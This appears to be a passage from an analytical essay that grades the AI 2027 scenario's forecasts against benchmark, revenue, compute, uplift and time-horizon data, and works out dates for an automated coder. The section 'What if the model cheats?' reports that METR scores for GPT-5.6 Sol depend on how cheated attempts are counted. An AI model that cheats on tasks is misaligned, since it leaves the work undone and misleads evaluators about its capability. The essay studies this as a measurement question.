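The pace is far more sensitive. The AI Futures Project's starting score of 72% probably came from OpenAI's announcement of o3. If we instead use the 69.1% that OpenAI later gave for o3, the rise to Opus 4.1's 74.5% is 34% of the forecast gain, not 19%. Chance also matters. If both the 72% and the 74.5% came from single runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their difference would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, nearly as large as the 2.5-point rise. The 12.2-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.1 is a safer basis for judging the pace because it is much larger than the noise.

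Faulty issues in the benchmark, rather than slower progress in AI, may explain some of the shortfall from the forecast, but the published scores don't show how much. Opus 4.1 failed about 128 issues, and up to 82 of them may have been faulty. If it passed 17 or fewer of the faulty ones, it solved 85% of the rest. But excluding the faulty issues would also raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to as much as 75%, and a forecaster who started from that score would probably have predicted more than 85%.

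Memorization could only have helped models reach 85% sooner, so correcting for it would make the delay longer. METR's study doesn't affect whether the forecast came true, because *AI 2027* predicted a test score.

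## Do other measures give the same verdict on the forecasts?

*AI 2027* looks more accurate on most other measures than on SWE-bench Verified. The *AI 2027* team estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace across all the scenario's numerical predictions, and in August 2026 they raised the estimate to 70–90%. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, but their forecasts for the other four benchmarks were about right or too low. Their revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure.

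These measures have counting problems too, because the grades depend on the starting value and on which predictions go into the average. For METR's time horizons, the grades also depend on how one scores a model that cheats.

### Averaging 15 predictions

The AI Futures Project got 65% by calculating a pace for each of 15 predictions, sorting the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. The result ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on the averaging method. The project used evidence only up to the end of 2025, but one author told a reader of its post that including the models of early 2026 probably wouldn't have changed much.

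Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper rejects these higher figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

The authors have a sound reason for using categories. They are fairly confident about how much compute companies will have, but much less confident about how capable it will make AI systems. Capability can be tracked directly, so compute shouldn't make up nearly half of the grade. However, one bad grade in a small category can lower the total a lot. Using categories gave the authors a worse grade than the alternative, so they can't have chosen this method to flatter themselves.

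### Revenue, valuation and compute

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would be $18 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's was about $20 billion.

OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than forecast. The company was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. In the comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Lifland put this at 44% of the forecast pace. He explained that the project's 80% grade for money averaged the scores for valuation and revenue, so revenue must have scored about 116%.

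Whether company valuations are on schedule depends on which figure one accepts. By spring 2026, Lifland thought they roughly were, because private trading in shares had put OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* had forecast for April. A reader disagreed, because OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion.

Compute growth was also mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. The project's best guess is that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project considers this estimate extremely uncertain because companies disclose so little about training.

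### How much faster does AI make AI research?

The prediction that matters most for the rest of *AI 2027* is about uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. An uplift of 2 means the research goes twice as fast as it would without AI. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the later chapters depend on it growing far beyond that.

Uplift also received one of the project's worst grades, at 17% of the forecast pace, mainly because the authors revised their estimate of the starting value. After publication, METR released a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The authors concluded that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

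An invented example shows how this can produce such a low grade. Suppose the authors estimated uplift at 1.3 in April 2025 and forecast 1.6 for December. They later decide it was really 1.1 in April and 1.35 in December. Uplift then rose by 0.25 instead of the forecast 0.3, or 83% of the forecast pace. But the December figure is only 0.05 above the original April estimate of 1.3, which gives 17%.

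The AI Futures Project's 72% starting score for SWE-bench Verified may have had a similar effect.

Kokotajlo explained in his reply on Second Thoughts that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower level. That makes the scenario late by a fairly constant amount, perhaps eight or nine months, rather than increasingly late. A pace multiplier describes such a delay poorly because it stretches the whole remaining timeline. In the same discussion, Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, but a pace that is 17% of the predicted one fits the authors' other explanations much better.

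However, nobody has good measurements of uplift. A survey of Anthropic's technical staff found a median coding speed-up of 2x, but research as a whole speeds up less than coding because experiments still have to wait for computers. A reader of the grading post noted that the individual self-reports of uplift published with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and that METR's trial had shown such self-reports to be unreliable.

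### Time horizons and a curve drawn in error

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

The AI Futures Project compared the growth of METR's 80% horizon with two forecast curves. The horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, chosen from those in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the project had originally shared, which differed from that trajectory because of an error.

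The 0.66 grade is fairer for what the project published, because it uses the curve readers saw, but 1.04 is better for judging the model behind the forecast. The authors lead with the higher grade, though they report both and call the original curve erroneous. They add that the grade would have fallen between the two if they had used their newer model in April 2025.

The same difficulty will arise again at the end of 2026. By then, the old model's trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours), while a hand-adjusted trajectory in the newer model reaches about a year (roughly 2,000 working hours). A reader reasonably asked which one was the prediction, since the second is about 17 times the first.

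The measurements have also become less precise. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. She now guessed that the longest horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

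The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would be almost no improvement on Opus 4.5, and the high end would be nearly 14 times Opus 4.5's horizon. METR had only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and it had guessed many of the human times instead of measuring them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The model looks much stronger when an occasional success is enough, as with pass@k compared with single attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

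Cotra now works at METR, so she knows these problems well. She relied partly on other evidence, such as agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But those tasks had unusually exact specifications, which makes them easier for an agent than most work of that length.

### What if the model cheats?

METR puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures must give the lowest figure, counting them as successes must give the highest, and leaving them out presumably gives the middle one.

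The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in spring 2026, that gap is more than 18 months of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, counting parallel attempts would probably have brought the date when scores reached 85% forward by less than five months.

Whether Sol fulfils Cotra's forecast of 24 hours depends on how cheating is scored. It falls short if cheating counts as failure, but passes easily under either of the other rules. It reaches her later guess of 100 hours only under the most generous rule.

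Counting a cheated attempt as a success makes little sense for a forecast about useful work, since the task remains undone. But counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving such attempts out seems like a reasonable compromise unless the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, in which case the score is misleading because it omits many true failures.

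A stricter definition of success can also shorten the horizon. In METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged the patches instead of automatic tests. An assessment by the chatbot GPT-5.4 Pro, which a reader posted under the AI Futures Project's grading post, cites this study.

### The survey's other questions

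The AI 2025 survey is a useful check because its forecasters answered several questions, and their answers on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be unusual. The table uses the results Epoch AI reports. The last column divides the actual rise by the rise the median respondent forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
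| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 56% when measured from o3's announced score. This was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks where progress fell short of the median forecast, since the final OSWorld score also exceeded its forecast.

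There is reason for some caution about the good results. Gemini 3 Pro's score settled the RE-Bench question, and Epoch's author thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest the tasks allow, so they can't have looked closely at the benchmark.

FrontierMath also has a mismatched starting score. The 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was about 18.7%. Scores on Epoch's tests therefore rose by 22 points, while the median respondent expected a rise of 16. The forecast looks almost perfect partly because the high starting score offset an underestimate of progress. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

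Many respondents expected Cybench to stay hard, but they did not extrapolate from earlier results. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking might attract unwelcome scrutiny, but Anthropic published its score.

The revenue forecast also began from an outdated value. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined figure at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to about 3.4 times its starting value. From the correct starting value, that would have given almost $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was about 4.8 times the correct starting value.

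Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the actual result of 80.9%, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the actual figure. The revenue result therefore surprised the forecasters more, although the SWE-bench miss has attracted more discussion.

Respondents' accuracy on the remaining questions was mixed. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. They correctly thought that its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would probably rise from low to medium. But they overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

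People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Accuracy on those questions is therefore weak evidence of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Cotra's two rounds of scoring

Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 went wrong in much the same way. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3's large jump about a week after she made her forecast. She also reports that she was far too pessimistic about annualized revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion and was actually about $30.5 billion.

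She had expected people to overestimate AI's usefulness and underestimate its benchmark scores, and was surprised that she had done the opposite. Part of the error in her revenue forecast came from the survey's low starting value. If she had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, she would have predicted about $24 billion.

In January 2026, she also made ten forecasts about practical tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

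Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving even the hardest problem, which all of them had failed the year before. An Anthropic model had also finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far beyond what agents could do, and Cotra couldn't tell whether an agent could manage a child's birthday party.

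These results measure progress against Cotra's expectations, which were probably slower than the *AI 2027* schedule. She also relied heavily on two AI models for scoring, and she points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Even so, some of the forecasts involve work that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure, and AI was on or ahead of schedule on most of those she could judge.

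### Is the average measuring the wrong things?

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected things only loosely related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He thought the most important part of the forecast was AI's effect on the speed of its own development, which scored only 17%.

Kokotajlo replied that revenue is quite directly related to real-world capability and had since risen above the scenario's forecast. He also explained the starting value of uplift. Newman thanked him and Lifland for the clarification and added corrections to his article.

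The corrections weaken Newman's use of the 17%, but he is still right that a company can earn a lot by selling a good coding assistant without having automated its research. The forecasts in *AI 2027* depend on automating research. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year by then, which Newman called extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores imply.

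One of Newman's readers described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, progress continues fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. Being nearly on schedule in the first story is weak evidence about whether the second will happen.

Newman had similarly argued in his article that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect complications make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland thought this went too far, because careful experiments should find some evidence before then, and Newman changed the sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge "much". Uplift seems the most promising measure for finding such evidence, but it also has the worst data.

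### From 65% to 70–90%

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) kept the 65% pace but moved its own forecasts for the Automated Coder substantially earlier. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

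They had decided that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and neither change was based on the 65% figure.

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of the increase came from revenue and valuations, which had caught up with or passed the forecasts since the first grading.

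But the authors had also changed what they were grading. They dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the late-2025 compute forecasts, so the forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified no longer counts. They split uplift into one estimate for publicly available AI and one for AI that companies use internally. These changes are sensible for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but they mean the 65% and the 70–90% don't measure the same thing.

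Uplift and public concern about AI still had low grades. Uplift was well below the others because of its starting value, and public concern was the scenario's largest error. In the comments, one of the authors granted that public concern perhaps shouldn't count, because more worry doesn't make AI more capable. Leaving it out would have raised the overall pace. A reader had argued that the survey result was still more trustworthy than the authors' impression that concern had grown, and the author agreed that people with no other evidence should trust the survey.

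The AI Futures Project also graded the events in the story. It thought the early-2026 chapter, about automated coding, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter did worse, because it had China bring its AI companies together in a national project, and the group saw no sign of this. The scenario also had the leading American company secure itself against professional criminals by then, but the group thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so.

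To turn a pace into a date, the project takes the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for the Automated Coder, 1.75 years after publication. It then calculates

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace.

The table adds the results for two of the SWE-bench paces.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 |
| 0.75 | The project's central figure | mid-2027 |
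| 0.65 | First grading | end of 2027 |
| 0.41 | Single-attempt SWE-bench scores, by the date they passed 85% | mid-2029 |
| 0.19 | SWE-bench scores at the deadline, from a starting score of 72% | mid-2034 |

Raising the pace from 65% to 75% brings the date forward by only about four months. Relying on SWE-bench Verified alone would delay it by years, and two readings of that benchmark give dates five years apart. This is a strong reason to average many measures. The formula is also sensitive to the milestone's date in the scenario. If that date is March 2027, which was used to choose the time-horizon trajectory, a pace of 75% gives late 2027 instead of mid-2027.

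Kokotajlo found it encouraging that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and that the *AI 2027* pace wasn't far off either. The agreement may be partly accidental. The forecasters chose many inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

The evidence for recent uplift also mixes two kinds of measurement. Surveys at Anthropic gave a median coding speed-up of 1.25x for Sonnet 4.5, among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. If we take these figures at face value, the gain over working without AI doubled about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and Kokotajlo used five months.

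In the end, he gave the 75% pace very little weight. It moved his own forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier.
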